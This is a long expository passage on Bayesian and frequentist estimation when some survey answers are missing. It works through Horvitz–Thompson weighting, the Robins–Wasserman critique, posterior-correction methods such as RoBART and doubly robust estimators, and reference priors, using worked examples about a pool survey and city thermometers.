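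Datta and Polson see the success of the exchangeable estimate as a case of Stein's paradox. Berger illustrates the paradox with a company statistician who has one noisy measurement each of a production process's reliability, the employees' health and a department's financial return. Pulling all three measurements towards zero by an amount that depends on all of them gives a smaller expected total squared error than reporting them as they are, whatever the true values. This guarantee covers the total error over all the unknowns but not the error in their average, and a statistician who pulls a million separate chances towards a common mean can still get ψ wrong by 0.24.

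### Modelling only the weighted answers

Robins and Wasserman describe an earlier proposal by Sims that needs no groups. The statistician calculates a single number for each resident drawn,

Z = RY/π(X),

and throws the other data away. In the pool survey, Z is 1.11 for a nearby resident who says yes, 10 for a distant resident who says yes, and 0 for everyone else. Its expected value is ψ, and its average in the sample is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. A Bayesian who models only the distribution of Z therefore gets a posterior for ψ that behaves like Horvitz–Thompson.

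On average, the survey produces 405 values of 1.11, 15 values of 10 and 580 zeros. Suppose the statistician starts with a uniform prior over all the ways of dividing probability among the three values. This adds one imaginary observation of each, so the posterior mean of ψ is

(406 × 1.11 + 16 × 10 + 581 × 0) / 1,003 ≈ 0.609,

with a standard deviation of about 0.041.

This is a small world in Savage's sense. Z is 0 for both the 80 people who said no and the 500 whom nobody visited, so the small world doesn't distinguish between them. The grouping method needs that distinction to reach a standard error of 0.033. Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They also point out that calculating Z makes the posterior depend on π, although π drops out of the likelihood for the original data.

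Discarding data does not remove the bias by itself. If the statistician looks only at Z but keeps the prior with a common mean, m, the probability of a 1.11 is 0.45m, the probability of a 10 is 0.05m, and the probability of a zero is 1 − 0.5m. The likelihood is proportional to m⁴²⁰(1 − 0.5m)⁵⁸⁰, which is highest at m = 0.84, the same wrong answer as before. The estimate improves only because Sims's model uses a new prior, which allows yeses from distant residents to be much rarer than the common-mean prior implies.

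The new prior also conflicts with facts known before the survey. It gives each value of Z an average probability of 1/3, so its expected value for ψ is about 3.7, but ψ is a share and cannot exceed 1. Staff also know that at most 5% of the residents drawn can have a Z of 10, because only half live far away and only a tenth of those get a visit. A thousand observations remove most of the resulting error, but not all of it. If everyone in the city would use the pool and the survey turned out exactly as expected, the estimate would still be 1.008. The statistician could add the missing limits to the prior, but would need to use the two groups to work them out.

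### A prior built around 1/π

Ritov and colleagues keep all the data and put π into the prior. They follow a suggestion that Harmeling and Toussaint made for outcomes with a normal distribution. The prior has one unknown number, τ, and gives each kind of resident an independent chance θ(x) with mean

p(x) = e^(τ/π(x)) / (1 + e^(τ/π(x))).

If τ is 0, every mean is 1/2. As τ rises, all the means rise towards 1, fastest for residents with a low chance of a visit. With a million kinds, ψ is practically equal to the average of p(x), so the statistician only has to learn τ.

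If staff interview at most one resident of each kind, the probability of a yes, given τ, is p(x). The log-likelihood is therefore

ℓ(τ) = Σ [Yᵢ log p(Xᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − p(Xᵢ))],

where the sum runs over the people interviewed. To find the τ that fits best, we differentiate. The derivative of p(x) with respect to τ is p(x)(1 − p(x))/π(x), and the factor p(x)(1 − p(x)) cancels, which leaves

dℓ/dτ = Σ (Yᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ).

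Each interview now has the Horvitz–Thompson weight, 1/π. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

(1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ/π(Xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ Rᵢp̂(Xᵢ)/π(Xᵢ),

where p̂ is the fitted p and both sums run over everyone drawn. The left side is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of ψ. The right side is what Horvitz–Thompson would give for the average of p̂(x) over the city, so it differs from that average by an error that shrinks at the root-n rate. In a large sample the Bayesian estimate of τ is very close to the best-fitting one. The Bayesian estimate of ψ is therefore the Horvitz–Thompson estimate plus an error of order 1/√n.

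That error is of the same order as the error of Horvitz–Thompson, so the two estimates converge at the same rate but may differ in accuracy. In the pool survey, the best fit is τ ≈ 0.075, which gives an estimate of 0.600. Over repeated surveys, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.044, slightly larger than Horvitz–Thompson's. The posterior standard deviation is only about 0.035, so a 95% posterior interval would contain the truth about 88% of the time.

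The interval is too narrow because the prior describes the city badly. With τ at 0.075, p(x) is 0.52 for nearby residents and 0.68 for distant ones, but the true averages are 0.9 and 0.3. The equation for τ weights these two errors so that they cancel in ψ. They would not cancel in an estimate for the distant half of the city alone, and Ritov and colleagues note that the prior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities.

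Adding a constant to the exponent, making it η + τ/π(x), solves most of these problems in the pool survey. The model can then fit both groups exactly, and it gives the same answer as grouping, apart from the effect of the priors. Robins and Wasserman likewise say that a prior chosen just right can reproduce their improved version of Horvitz–Thompson, the logistic regression with 1/π(x) among its predictors.

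### Predicting new surveys

In *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, Dan Simpson keeps π out of the prior and uses it only after calculating the posterior. In his version, each kind of resident has an unknown average answer, with an independent normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation s. Individual answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. After k interviews with one kind of resident, the posterior mean of their average answer is the sum of the k answers divided by k + 1/s².

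Simpson then uses the posterior to predict new surveys under the same lottery. In a very large imaginary survey, staff would draw every kind of resident many times, and the number drawn of each kind would be close to the number visited divided by π(x). Simpson replaces the number drawn with this quotient in the formula for the average answer, then uses the numbers of visits from the actual survey. The result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, except that it multiplies the answers from each kind of resident by a factor that Simpson writes as 1 − 1/(s²k) and treats as close to 1.

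It is small if staff have interviewed many residents of every kind they visited, or if s is large. When they have interviewed only one of each, the exact factor is 1/(1 + 1/s²). This is 0.99 for s = 10. For s = 1 it is 1/2, so the estimate is half the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and Simpson's approximation is worse still, giving a factor of 0. A larger survey would help only once staff began to meet the same kinds of resident again.

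The same calculation for the pool survey, with a uniform prior on each θ(x), counts a yes as 2/3 and a no as 1/3. Weighting these by 1/π gives

[(405 × 2/3 + 45 × 1/3)/0.9 + (15 × 2/3 + 35 × 1/3)/0.1] / 1,000 ≈ 0.533.

This is much better than the ordinary posterior mean under that prior, 0.50006, but it is still two-thirds of the way from the Horvitz–Thompson estimate to the prior mean of 0.5.

Using the actual numbers of visits has a more basic problem. In the enormous imaginary survey, each of the million kinds gets a weight of about one millionth, which is its share of the residents drawn. In the actual survey, the number of visits divided by 1,000π(x) is 1/900 for a nearby kind that staff visited, 1/100 for a distant one, and 0 for the 999,500 kinds they did not visit. If the statistician kept the predicted numbers instead of switching to the actual ones, the average would again be the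 ordinary posterior mean, 0.50006. The switch introduces the Horvitz–Thompson weights, and neither the posterior nor the imaginary surveys justify making it when most kinds are unseen.

Simpson defends the method by arguing that parameters are only devices for describing data, and that a Bayesian always needs information from outside the posterior to connect them to a real population. He says he would probably not go to this much trouble in practice. For similar applied problems, he has used multilevel regression and poststratification, which models how the strata resemble each other and then weights the predictions by each stratum's share of the population.

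His advice to take the posterior's predictions seriously is useful even if this derivation fails. Under the common-mean prior, the posterior predicts that about 42 of the 50 interviews with distant residents will end in a yes. Only 15 did, about ten standard deviations too few. A statistician who compared predictions with results separately for each value of π would see that the prior was wrong, and could switch to one with different means for the groups.

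### Frequentist pursuit

Robins and Wasserman agree that modelling Z, or choosing the right prior, gives a good estimate. They call this "frequentist pursuit", meaning Bayesian inference carefully manipulated to produce an answer with good frequentist properties. They see nothing wrong with it but ask why anyone would bother, since the frequentist estimator already has those properties. They think someone who wants to be a Bayesian should accept that the posterior will miss the truth.

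Sims replied in the comments on Wasserman's blog that assuming θ and π are independent is a poor way to express ignorance. If they were independent, a statistician could discard everyone staff didn't visit and treat the rest as an ordinary sample. Someone who assumes independence therefore claims to be sure that the problem's main complication is absent. On this view, a prior that allows for a link between θ and π is more modest, and adopting it isn't manipulative.

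The pool survey supports Sims, because its answers contain overwhelming evidence of a link. Suppose a statistician gives a prior probability of one in a million to the two groups having different means, and otherwise assumes a common mean. If all the unknown means have uniform priors, the survey's results (405 yeses in 450 nearby interviews and 15 in 50 distant ones) are over 10¹⁷ times as probable with two means as with one. After the survey, the statistician would consider a link more than 100 billion times as probable as no link, and would estimate ψ at about 0.60. A small prior probability of a link is therefore enough for the repair to work, provided that it covers the kind of link that exists.

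Giving a link a small prior probability is not enough when the link is weaker. Suppose the true averages are 0.65 for nearby residents and 0.55 for distant ones. The common-mean estimate then tends toward 0.64 instead of 0.60, an error of nearly two of its standard deviations. But 50 distant interviews are too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably, so a statistician who gave a link a one-in-a-million chance would usually keep the common mean and report 0.64 with too much confidence. In such a survey, the answer depends on the prior probability of a link.

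The lottery matters to this Bayesian too, because it decides the visits. The people interviewed in each group are therefore a fair sample of that group, and the statistician needs no opinion about whether keen swimmers are more likely to be at home. *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)* (Gelman, 2013) quotes Wasserman's 2008 claim that methods such as randomised experiments "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference" and compares it with a 2013 remark in which he accepts that randomisation does have a role there.

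Accuracy alone is not a reason to group by π, because the improved frequentist regression also has a standard error of 0.033 in the pool survey. Robins and Wasserman's question of why anyone would bother therefore still needs an answer. One answer is that a Bayesian can more easily add other information. Suppose earlier surveys in similar towns give the statistician an opinion about distant residents equivalent to 100 interviews, 30 of which ended in a yes. Combining this with the 50 distant interviews reduces the posterior standard deviation of ψ from about 0.033 to 0.020, though the gain is real only if the other towns are in fact similar.

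The charge applies more to some of the repairs than to others. Nobody believes that the expected share of residents who would use a pool is 3.7, so the uniform prior for Z cannot be a belief prior for someone who knows how the survey works. The prior with only τ/π in the exponent implies that the people the lottery rarely selects want the pool most if most people want it, and least if most people don't. It is hard to think of a city where anyone would believe this. Ritov and colleagues present this prior as one for pragmatic Bayesians, not for those whose priors express beliefs. Simpson's prior could express somebody's beliefs, but his estimate does not follow from it.

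A prior that gives separate means to groups with different π can express a real belief. In the pool survey, distance affects both π and θ. In the heart attack study, a colleague who reads the epidemiologist's design before seeing any results has good reason to expect a rising curve, whatever a frequentist thinks of the resulting estimate. Adding a constant to the τ/π prior makes it more believable for the same reason, though a statistician who had never heard of Horvitz–Thompson would have little reason to choose 1/π(x) over π(x).

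The university's survey of firstborn students is different, because the designers were not thinking about birth order. A statistician who sincerely expects no link there would combine all the answers. Grouping them anyway can make the estimate considerably less precise. If θ(x) averaged 0.6 in both halves of the city in the pool survey, the standard error would be about 0.037 with separate means and 0.022 with a common one. Someone who accepts the larger error only to get a guarantee for every possible θ is doing what Robins and Wasserman describe, even though the same prior would be an honest belief in the heart attack study.

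## Correcting the posterior of a large model for one quantity

Grouping residents by their chance of a visit gives a good estimate of ψ, but a statistician may also want a detailed model of θ(x), for example to predict who will use the pool. Several recent methods start with a flexible Bayesian model of the whole function θ and then use π to adjust its posterior for one average. Most of this work is about the effects of medical treatments and social programmes.

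### From surveys to treatments

Suppose a trial tests a drug on 500 mild and 500 severe cases of a disease. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the trial reveals only one. The patients who get the drug are like the residents whom staff interviewed. R is 1 for them, Y is whether a patient recovers with the drug, and π(x), the propensity score, is the chance that a patient with features x gets it. Suppose mild cases have a 0.9 chance of getting the drug and severe cases a 0.1 chance, and 90% of mild and 30% of severe cases recover with it. Then about 84% of treated patients recover, but only 60% of all patients would recover if everyone took the drug.

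The statistician estimates the 60% recovery rate with the drug, then uses the untreated patients and 1 − π(x) to estimate the recovery rate without it. The difference between the two is the estimated average treatment effect. *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference* (Ray and van der Vaart, 2018) therefore treats the missing-outcome problem as half of a treatment-effect problem.

In a trial, the investigator knows π. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, so the statistician has to estimate π from who received it. The statistician must also assume that patients with the same recorded features differ only by chance in whether they get the drug, which a trial guarantees by assigning the drug by lottery.

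### A correction for each draw

Yiu, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Semiparametric posterior corrections*, leave the prior alone and correct the posterior. With π known, their one-step correction works like this for the pool survey:

1. Draw an outcome function θ* from the posterior.
2. Draw n random weights that add up to 1, by drawing n independent numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their total.
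3. Use these weights to average θ*(x) over all n units, including those with no recorded outcome.
4. Add the weighted average of R/π(x) times the residual, Y − θ*(x).
5. Repeat a few thousand times and treat the results as the distribution of ψ.

Each repetition produces the number

ψ* = Σ Wᵢ [θ*(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − θ*(Xᵢ))],

where Wᵢ is the random weight of unit i.

Suppose a crude model of the pool survey gives every resident the same chance, m, of using the pool. The posterior for m centres on 0.84. At that value, the model predicts 378 yeses from the 450 nearby interviews and 42 from the 50 distant ones. Staff heard 405 and 15, which is 27 more than predicted nearby and 27 fewer far away. Dividing by π turns these differences into 30 more and 270 fewer. With equal weights of 1/1,000, the correction is (30 − 270)/1,000 = −0.24, which lowers the estimate to 0.60.

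With equal weights, a draw of m = 0.80 or m = 0.90 would also end up at exactly 0.60. The corrected distribution would have no spread, as if the statistician were certain. The random weights prevent this. They come from the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It treats the observed units as the only kinds that exist, and the weights represent uncertainty about how common each kind is.

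In the pool survey, the random weights give the corrected distribution a standard deviation of about 0.050. Separate chances for the two halves of the city would reduce it to about 0.035. Horvitz–Thompson, which is the same formula with θ* set to zero, has a standard error of 0.041. The correction removes the bias of a bad model, but the bad model still makes the estimate less precise than it would be with no model.

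Yiu and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data from a 2016 causal inference competition, using Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a popular flexible model. They report that it gave the best estimates and intervals of all the methods, and that no other method's intervals contained the truth as often as they should under every simulated mechanism. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) extends the correction to mediation, the question of how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

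### What "doubly robust" means

When nobody knows π, the statistician replaces it with an estimate, π̂. For a fixed θ*, the weighted residual then has an average of (π(x)/π̂(x))(θ(x) − θ*(x)) among units with features x. Adding θ*(x), subtracting θ(x) and averaging over the population gives the remaining bias:

E[(1 − π(X)/π̂(X)) (θ*(X) − θ(X))].

This is an average of products, and each product is zero if either π̂(x) or θ*(x) is right. An estimator is doubly robust if it gets close to the truth in large samples when at least one of the models for π and θ is correct. An error in θ* matters only where π̂ is also wrong, so statisticians say the correction removes first-order bias and leaves second-order bias.

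For example, suppose both models are right about nearby residents, but for distant residents θ* is 0.4 instead of 0.3 and π̂ is 0.12 instead of 0.10. Averaging θ* over the city gives 0.65, and weighting the yeses by 1/π̂ gives 0.575. The corrected estimate tends towards 0.608. Its error is the 0.1 error in θ* times the 1/6 relative error in the weight, halved because only half the city's residents are distant.

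For the corrected intervals to be reliable in large samples, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. This happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 people, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so each model can be much less accurate than the final estimate. If a simple, correct model of π is available, the error in θ* can shrink at any rate. Yiu and colleagues also require π to stay above some fixed positive number, and they limit how complicated the functions θ* and π* in the posterior can be. In their version, each repetition draws π* from a posterior for π instead of using a single estimate.

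### Putting the estimated propensity score in the prior

Ray and van der Vaart change the prior instead. In their model,

θ(x) = e^(w(x) + λ/π̂(x)) / (1 + e^(w(x) + λ/π̂(x))),

where w is a flexible function that expresses the statistician's beliefs about the outcomes, and λ is an extra unknown number with a normal prior. The earlier prior with η + τ/π(x) in the exponent was a simple case, with a constant in place of w(x). The term λ/π̂(x) lets the posterior move in the direction that matters most for ψ. Saarela, Belzile and Stephens (2017) trace a related idea to Robins, who pointed out in 2005 that an outcome model gives a doubly robust estimate if its predictors include a particular function of the propensity score, the "clever covariate".

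Ray and van der Vaart estimate π from a separate set of data and then hold it fixed. This gives an ordinary posterior, from a prior that somebody could write down before seeing the main data. Every draw of θ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does its average. The one-step correction lacks this advantage, but it works with existing software for any posterior, whereas a new prior may require new software.

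Their method is doubly robust in only one direction, since a very smooth θ can make up for a rough π but not the reverse. It also requires the product of the errors in estimating θ and π to shrink faster than 1/√n, and the posterior for θ must not be too complicated. Smoothness here is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. With four features, standard doubly robust estimators need θ and π to have a smoothness of about 2 each if they are equally smooth. Robins and others have built more elaborate frequentist estimators that need only 1 each, and Ray and van der Vaart leave open whether a Bayesian method can match them.

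### When the model has already used the answers

The one-step correction can fail when a very flexible model fits its own data too closely. Suppose the statistician goes back to independent uniform priors for the million kinds of resident. A yes raises the estimate of that resident's θ(x) from 1/2 to 2/3, so the residual is 1/3 instead of 1/2. The residuals are all too small, which makes the correction too small as well.

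In the pool survey, averaging the posterior mean of θ(x) over the 1,000 residents drawn gives 0.557. The correction adds 0.067, for an estimate of 0.623. In a city where θ(x) is 0.9 for everyone, the corrected estimate would be 0.833. More interviews would not help as long as nearly all the people interviewed differed in kind from one another. Yiu and colleagues' limits on complexity rule out cases like this one.

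The remedy is to calculate each resident's residual from a model fitted to other people. The data used to fit that model include no one of the same kind as the resident, so it predicts 1/2, and the corrected estimates are 0.60 and 0.90.

Breunig, Liu and Yu (2026), in *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, use this idea to repair the one-step correction for BART. BART adds up many small decision trees, typically 200, each of which sorts people into groups by their features, so its outcome functions jump at the boundaries between groups. Under their assumptions, the repair is essential unless θ depends on one feature or is a sum of functions of one feature each.

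Their method, RoBART, divides the sample into five parts. For each part, it draws θ* from a posterior that uses only the people in that part, and takes π̂ and a second estimate of the outcome function, θ̂, from everyone else. The bias left in a one-step draw is approximately the average of (1 − R/π)(θ* − θ). RoBART estimates it by putting θ̂ and π̂ in place of θ and π, then subtracts the estimate from the draw. The mean of the corrected draws is exactly the average of

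θ̂(X) + (R/π̂(X)) (Y − θ̂(X)),

which is a standard frequentist estimator called double machine learning. The posterior draws affect only the spread around it.

Breunig and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with five features and an outcome that was sometimes missing, running 1,000 simulations for each design. These are their results for samples of 1,000 people in the simplest and most complicated designs. Coverage is the share of simulations in which the 95% interval contained the true value.

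| Method | Simple: bias | Coverage | Length | Complicated: bias | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected BART | 0.088 | 81.3% | 0.331 | 0.174 | 42.6% | 0.315 |
| One-step correction | 0.069 | 87.9% | 0.343 | 0.146 | 59.4% | 0.328 |
| One-step with fixed π̂ | 0.077 | 88.2% | 0.433 | 0.139 | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| RoBART | 0.010 | 94.8% | 0.421 | 0.041 | 91.8% | 0.480 |
| Double machine learning | 0.011 | 94.1% | 0.413 | 0.040 | 87.5% | 0.441 |

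With 2,000 people in the complicated design, coverage was 92.7% for RoBART and 63.5% for the ordinary one-step correction. The one-step correction did much better in the 2016 competition. One likely reason for the difference is that outcomes in every design here depend on combinations of features, and Breunig and colleagues expect the correction to fail in such cases.

The designs also favour RoBART because it estimates π with a regression that includes all pairwise combinations of the features, and the true π has exactly that form. The fairest comparison is with the third row, which uses the same kind of estimate of π but omits the final correction, and RoBART still does far better. Its advantage over double machine learning is smaller. The two methods give the same estimate apart from simulation error, so the advantage comes from RoBART's intervals, which are about 9% longer in the complicated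 design.

In a real study of 2,330 children, the correction made little difference. Uncorrected BART estimated that school meal programmes raised body mass index by 0.15 on average, and RoBART estimated 0.07. Both intervals were almost 0.9 wide and included zero.

Breunig and colleagues prove that Ray and van der Vaart's posterior has the same leading bias as the one-step correction. Their earlier method, in *Double Robust Bayesian Inference on Average Treatment Effects* (2025), therefore combined an adjusted prior like Ray and van der Vaart's with an explicit correction to the posterior. This restored the missing half of double robustness, so a smooth π could make up for a rough θ. But the adjusted prior is difficult to build into BART, and RoBART doesn't use it.

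RoBART's guarantee requires that π stay away from zero and that the error in θ̂ and θ*, multiplied by the largest error in π̂, shrink faster than 1/√n. The second condition holds automatically in a trial with known π. For a smoothed version of BART with four relevant features, Breunig and colleagues require the product of the smoothness levels of θ and π to exceed 4. Levels of 1 and 5 are enough, whereas without the correction both would have to exceed 2. The theorem for BART also assumes that outcomes are normally distributed around θ(x) with a known variance, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no answers.

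### Learning the bias from weighted residuals

Sert, Chakrabortty and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Bayesian semiparametric causal inference*, treat the bias as an unknown quantity with a posterior. They fit the models for θ and π to one part of the data and take one draw from each posterior. In the rest of the data, they calculate a weighted residual for each treated person and fit a small Bayesian model to these residuals. The unknown mean in this model is the bias of the drawn θ*. A second model then estimates ψ, averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the bias. They repeat this with the parts swapped and combine the results.

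Suppose the drawn function gives everyone in the pool survey a 0.84 chance. Each weight is the overall chance of an interview divided by π(x), so the weights are 0.56 for nearby residents and 5 for distant ones. Over the 500 people interviewed, the weighted residuals average −0.24, which is the right correction. As in Sims's model of RY/π, the statistician discards most of the detail in the data before applying Bayes' theorem. But Sert and colleagues subtract a prediction first, so a good model of θ makes the weighted data less variable.

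When π is unknown, they need both models to be correct and the product of the models' errors to shrink faster than 1/√n for the intervals to be reliable. They prove that if only one model is correct, the posterior still converges to the true value, but only as fast as the correct model's error shrinks. That may be slower than 1/√n, so double robustness keeps the estimate consistent but doesn't guarantee a reliable interval.

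### Reweighting the draws

Orihara, Momozaki and Sugasawa (2025), in *Bayesian Doubly Robust Causal Inference via Posterior Coupling*, keep the draws of θ* and π* but reweight the pairs. They fit the two models separately and calculate B, the average weighted residual, for every pair of draws. Each pair gets a weight proportional to e^(λB), with λ chosen to make the weighted average of B zero. The reweighted posterior is the closest to the original, by a standard measure of distance, of all the distributions that meet this condition.

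They tested this on simulated studies with four features and a true treatment effect of 110. When both models were right, the typical error was 0.106 with 500 people, compared with 0.109 for a standard doubly robust estimator and 0.101 for the outcome model alone. The harder test used a correct propensity model and an outcome model that left out three of the four features. These are the results for 500 people:

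| Method | Bias | Typical error | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 2.56 | 3.43 | 79.9% | 8.98 |
| Posterior coupling | 1.20 | 1.73 | 98.6% | 8.96 |
| Coupling with pruning | 0.43 | 1.35 | 98.6% | 8.08 |
| Weighting with the Bayesian bootstrap | 0.01 | 1.09 | 93.7% | 3.88 |

Orihara and colleagues prove that coupling is doubly robust, but tripling the sample reduced its bias only from 1.20 to 1.07. They explain that one of the theorem's conditions fails here because a few draws receive very large weights. Pruning, which discards draws with small weights, reduced the bias to 0.18 in the larger sample.

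In the crude model of the pool survey, B is zero only if m is about 0.60, which is more than 14 posterior standard deviations below 0.84. A computer could draw millions of values of m without getting one that low, so there would be no suitable draws to reweight. Even an exact calculation would give a distribution that is too narrow. Its standard deviation would be about 0.024, while the estimate would vary from survey to survey with a standard error of 0.040. Coupling is therefore better suited to an outcome model that is only slightly wrong.

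### The dispute over Bayesian weighting

Statisticians argued about whether weighting by 1/π could be Bayesian at all before most of these methods existed. Saarela, Stephens and colleagues (2015) studied whether interrupting HIV treatment speeds up liver damage in people who also have hepatitis C. They used data on more than a thousand patients from clinic visits about six months apart. Because a patient's health and treatment affected each other over time, a full model would have had to describe the whole history. Weighting avoids this, and they proposed what they called the first fully Bayesian version.

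They imagine a second population in which treatment does not depend on the patients' features, and choose the summary that maximises expected utility there. The expectation over this imaginary population equals a weighted expectation over the real one, and they use the Bayesian bootstrap to describe the real one. For the pool survey, each set of random weights would give the estimate

Σ WᵢRᵢYᵢ/π(Xᵢ) divided by Σ WᵢRᵢ/π(Xᵢ).

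The results would centre on 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

In their reply, Robins and colleagues argued that this could not be Bayesian inference, summing up their objection as "There is no Bayes but Bayes". Their reason was that Saarela and colleagues had assumed independent priors for the outcomes and the treatment assignment. Such priors keep π out of the posterior for θ, and therefore out of the posterior for ψ.

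Dependent priors make the posterior for ψ depend on π, but they also let the outcomes affect beliefs about π. Suppose staff have lost the records of the lottery, and the prior links a high θ(x) to a high π(x). Unexpectedly many yeses from one district would then raise the estimated chance of a visit there, even though the answers played no part in the lottery. If the outcome model is wrong, its errors also affect π̂, and the estimate of ψ is no longer doubly robust. Many statisticians prevent this by estimating π first and ignoring what the outcomes imply about it. Robins and colleagues accept that this can be useful, but deny that it is truly Bayesian.

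One defence is that the Bayesian bootstrap has its own prior, which is the limit of standard priors called Dirichlet processes as the information in them goes to zero. These priors describe the joint distribution of everything staff record, without separate parameters for θ and π, so the argument from independent priors does not apply. The average of RY/π(X) is a property of that distribution, and its posterior does depend on the known function π.

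But the bootstrap conflicts with what the staff know about the lottery. If every resident drawn is of a different kind, the bootstrap treats the kinds that staff visited as certain to get a visit and the others as certain not to. The real chances were 0.9 and 0.1, and the average of RY/π(X) equals ψ only under those chances. The statistician therefore gets the answer from a distribution that contradicts the chances needed to interpret that answer.

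The other defence starts from the decision. A person who has to report one number can choose a loss function for that number without describing everything that produced the data. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, credit Stephens and others with a 2023 argument of this kind that also uses the Bayesian bootstrap. Alexopoulos and Demiris's own method raises the likelihood to a power, chosen to make estimates and intervals for the treatment effect as accurate as possible. They prove that when a simple normal model is correct, the best power is 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. This defence gives a good reason to focus on the treatment effect, but someone who already has a posterior for θ still needs a reason to use different probabilities when reporting its average.

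Robins and colleagues offer a compromise in which the Bayesian sees only a chosen summary of the data, calculated with π, and updates on that. The method of Sert and colleagues comes close to this, since its final steps use weighted residuals in place of the full data. Updating on the summary gives a genuine posterior for someone who knows only the summary, but the statistician has seen the rest of the data and must ignore it.

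### What the correction gives up

The one-step distribution for the pool survey cannot be the posterior of any prior on θ. Every such prior keeps θ(x) between 0 and 1, so it gives no probability to a ψ above 1. In the one-step correction, the random weights can fall almost entirely on one distant resident who said yes. With m at 0.84, the value of ψ is then close to 0.84 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.44. This is so improbable that it makes no practical difference, but a true posterior would rule it out.

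Breunig and colleagues acknowledge that using separate estimates of θ and π "deviates from the Bayesian principle in the strict sense". They describe RoBART as calibrated Bayes, a term from Rubin, and connect it with the pragmatic Bayesians of Ritov and colleagues.

The correction also complicates later updates. If staff interview another 200 residents, they cannot update the corrected distribution with Bayes' theorem, because that distribution covers only ψ and gives no probabilities for the new answers. They have to update the original posterior and correct it again. In the crude model, the original posterior still gives every resident about a 0.84 chance of using the pool, although the corrected distribution puts the average of those chances at 0.60.

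## Whether one prior can answer many questions

A statistician who corrects a posterior for one average ends up with two conflicting sets of probabilities. A better prior might make the correction unnecessary, but a prior that works well for one question can fail badly on another, even in problems much simpler than the pool survey.

### One hundred thermometers

Suppose the city owns 100 thermometers, and μᵢ is the number of degrees by which thermometer i reads too high. Staff test each thermometer once and get a result xᵢ, which is μᵢ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They use a flat prior, which treats all values of μᵢ as equally likely, so the posterior for μᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and standard deviation 1. For a single thermometer this is sensible, and the interval xᵢ ± 1.96 contains the true error 95% of the time.

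The city's manager asks how accurate the thermometers are overall, as measured by the sum of their squared errors, Σμᵢ². The average square of a normal quantity is its mean squared plus its variance, so the posterior mean of the sum is

Σ(xᵢ² + 1) = Σxᵢ² + 100.

Suppose every thermometer is perfect. The test results are then pure noise, each xᵢ² averages 1, and Σxᵢ² is about 100. Staff therefore estimate the sum of squared errors as about 200, and would report that a typical thermometer is wrong by about 1.4 degrees. The posterior variance is 2 × 100 + 4Σxᵢ², or about 600, so the standard deviation is about 25. The true sum, 0, is about eight standard deviations below the estimate.

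The estimate is too high because it counts the noise twice. Noise in the test results adds about 100 to Σxᵢ², and the posterior adds another 100 for the uncertainty about each μᵢ. A frequentist would subtract 100 from Σxᵢ² instead of adding it, which gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 14. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, cite a 1959 paper by Charles Stein for this example. They point out that as the number of thermometers grows, the estimated average squared error tends to the true average plus 2, and the posterior concentrates sharply around this wrong value. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide normal one makes practically no difference.

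The flat prior strongly favors large values of the sum Σμᵢ². If we treat the 100 errors as the coordinates of a point, the square root of the sum is the point's distance from the origin. Doubling the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰, so the flat prior gives distances below 20 about 10³⁰ times as much weight as distances below 10.

### Priors that change with the question

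In 1979 José Bernardo proposed a way to derive a prior from the statistical model instead of from anyone's opinions. Roughly, a reference prior is the one under which we expect to learn the most from the data about a chosen quantity. The choice of quantity matters when a model has several unknowns. The reference prior for a single thermometer's error is flat. The reference prior for the distance from the origin, √Σμᵢ², is proportional to one over the 99th power of that distance, which cancels the growth in volume with distance and makes all distances equally likely. If Σxᵢ² is 100, the posterior mean of Σμᵢ² under this prior is about 8.

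Someone who used each prior for its own question could not be stating beliefs. If each μᵢ has a normal posterior with mean xᵢ and variance 1, the expected value of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1. Expected values add whether or not the errors are correlated, so every joint distribution with these marginal posteriors gives Σμᵢ² an expected value of 200, not 8. A bookmaker could sell this person 100 tickets, each paying one of the μᵢ², for 200 in total, buy back a single ticket paying their sum for about 8, and make a certain profit of about 192.

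Even people who use reference priors, who mostly don't claim to be stating beliefs, sometimes want a single prior. Berger and colleagues mention that prediction and decision analysis involve many unknowns at once, and that using a different prior for every question means repeating a long computation each time. For the thermometers, they recommend a prior under which each μᵢ is normal with mean 0 and an unknown variance τ², whose own prior density is proportional to 1/(1 + τ²). If the test results are no more spread out than noise would make them, the posterior concentrates on small values of τ² and pulls all the estimated errors towards 0. This prior works well both for the errors of single thermometers and for the sum of their squares.

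Averaging priors does not always produce a good one. For two related normal measurements, such as height and weight, there are two standard priors, each of which works well for one measurement's mean and standard deviation and badly for the other's. Giving each a probability of 1/2 produces a prior that is worse than either, but multiplying their densities and taking the square root produces a good one. *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) concedes that probably no single prior can be optimal for everything. Even for one normal measurement, the mean and the standard deviation share a reference prior, but their ratio needs a different one.

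The recommended prior for the thermometers also stops working when the manager asks about some of them separately. Suppose the city has 10,000 thermometers, half of them indoors and perfect. The rest are outdoors, with an average squared error of 0.5. These are the estimates of the average squared error, leaving out small random errors:

| | Indoors | Outdoors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
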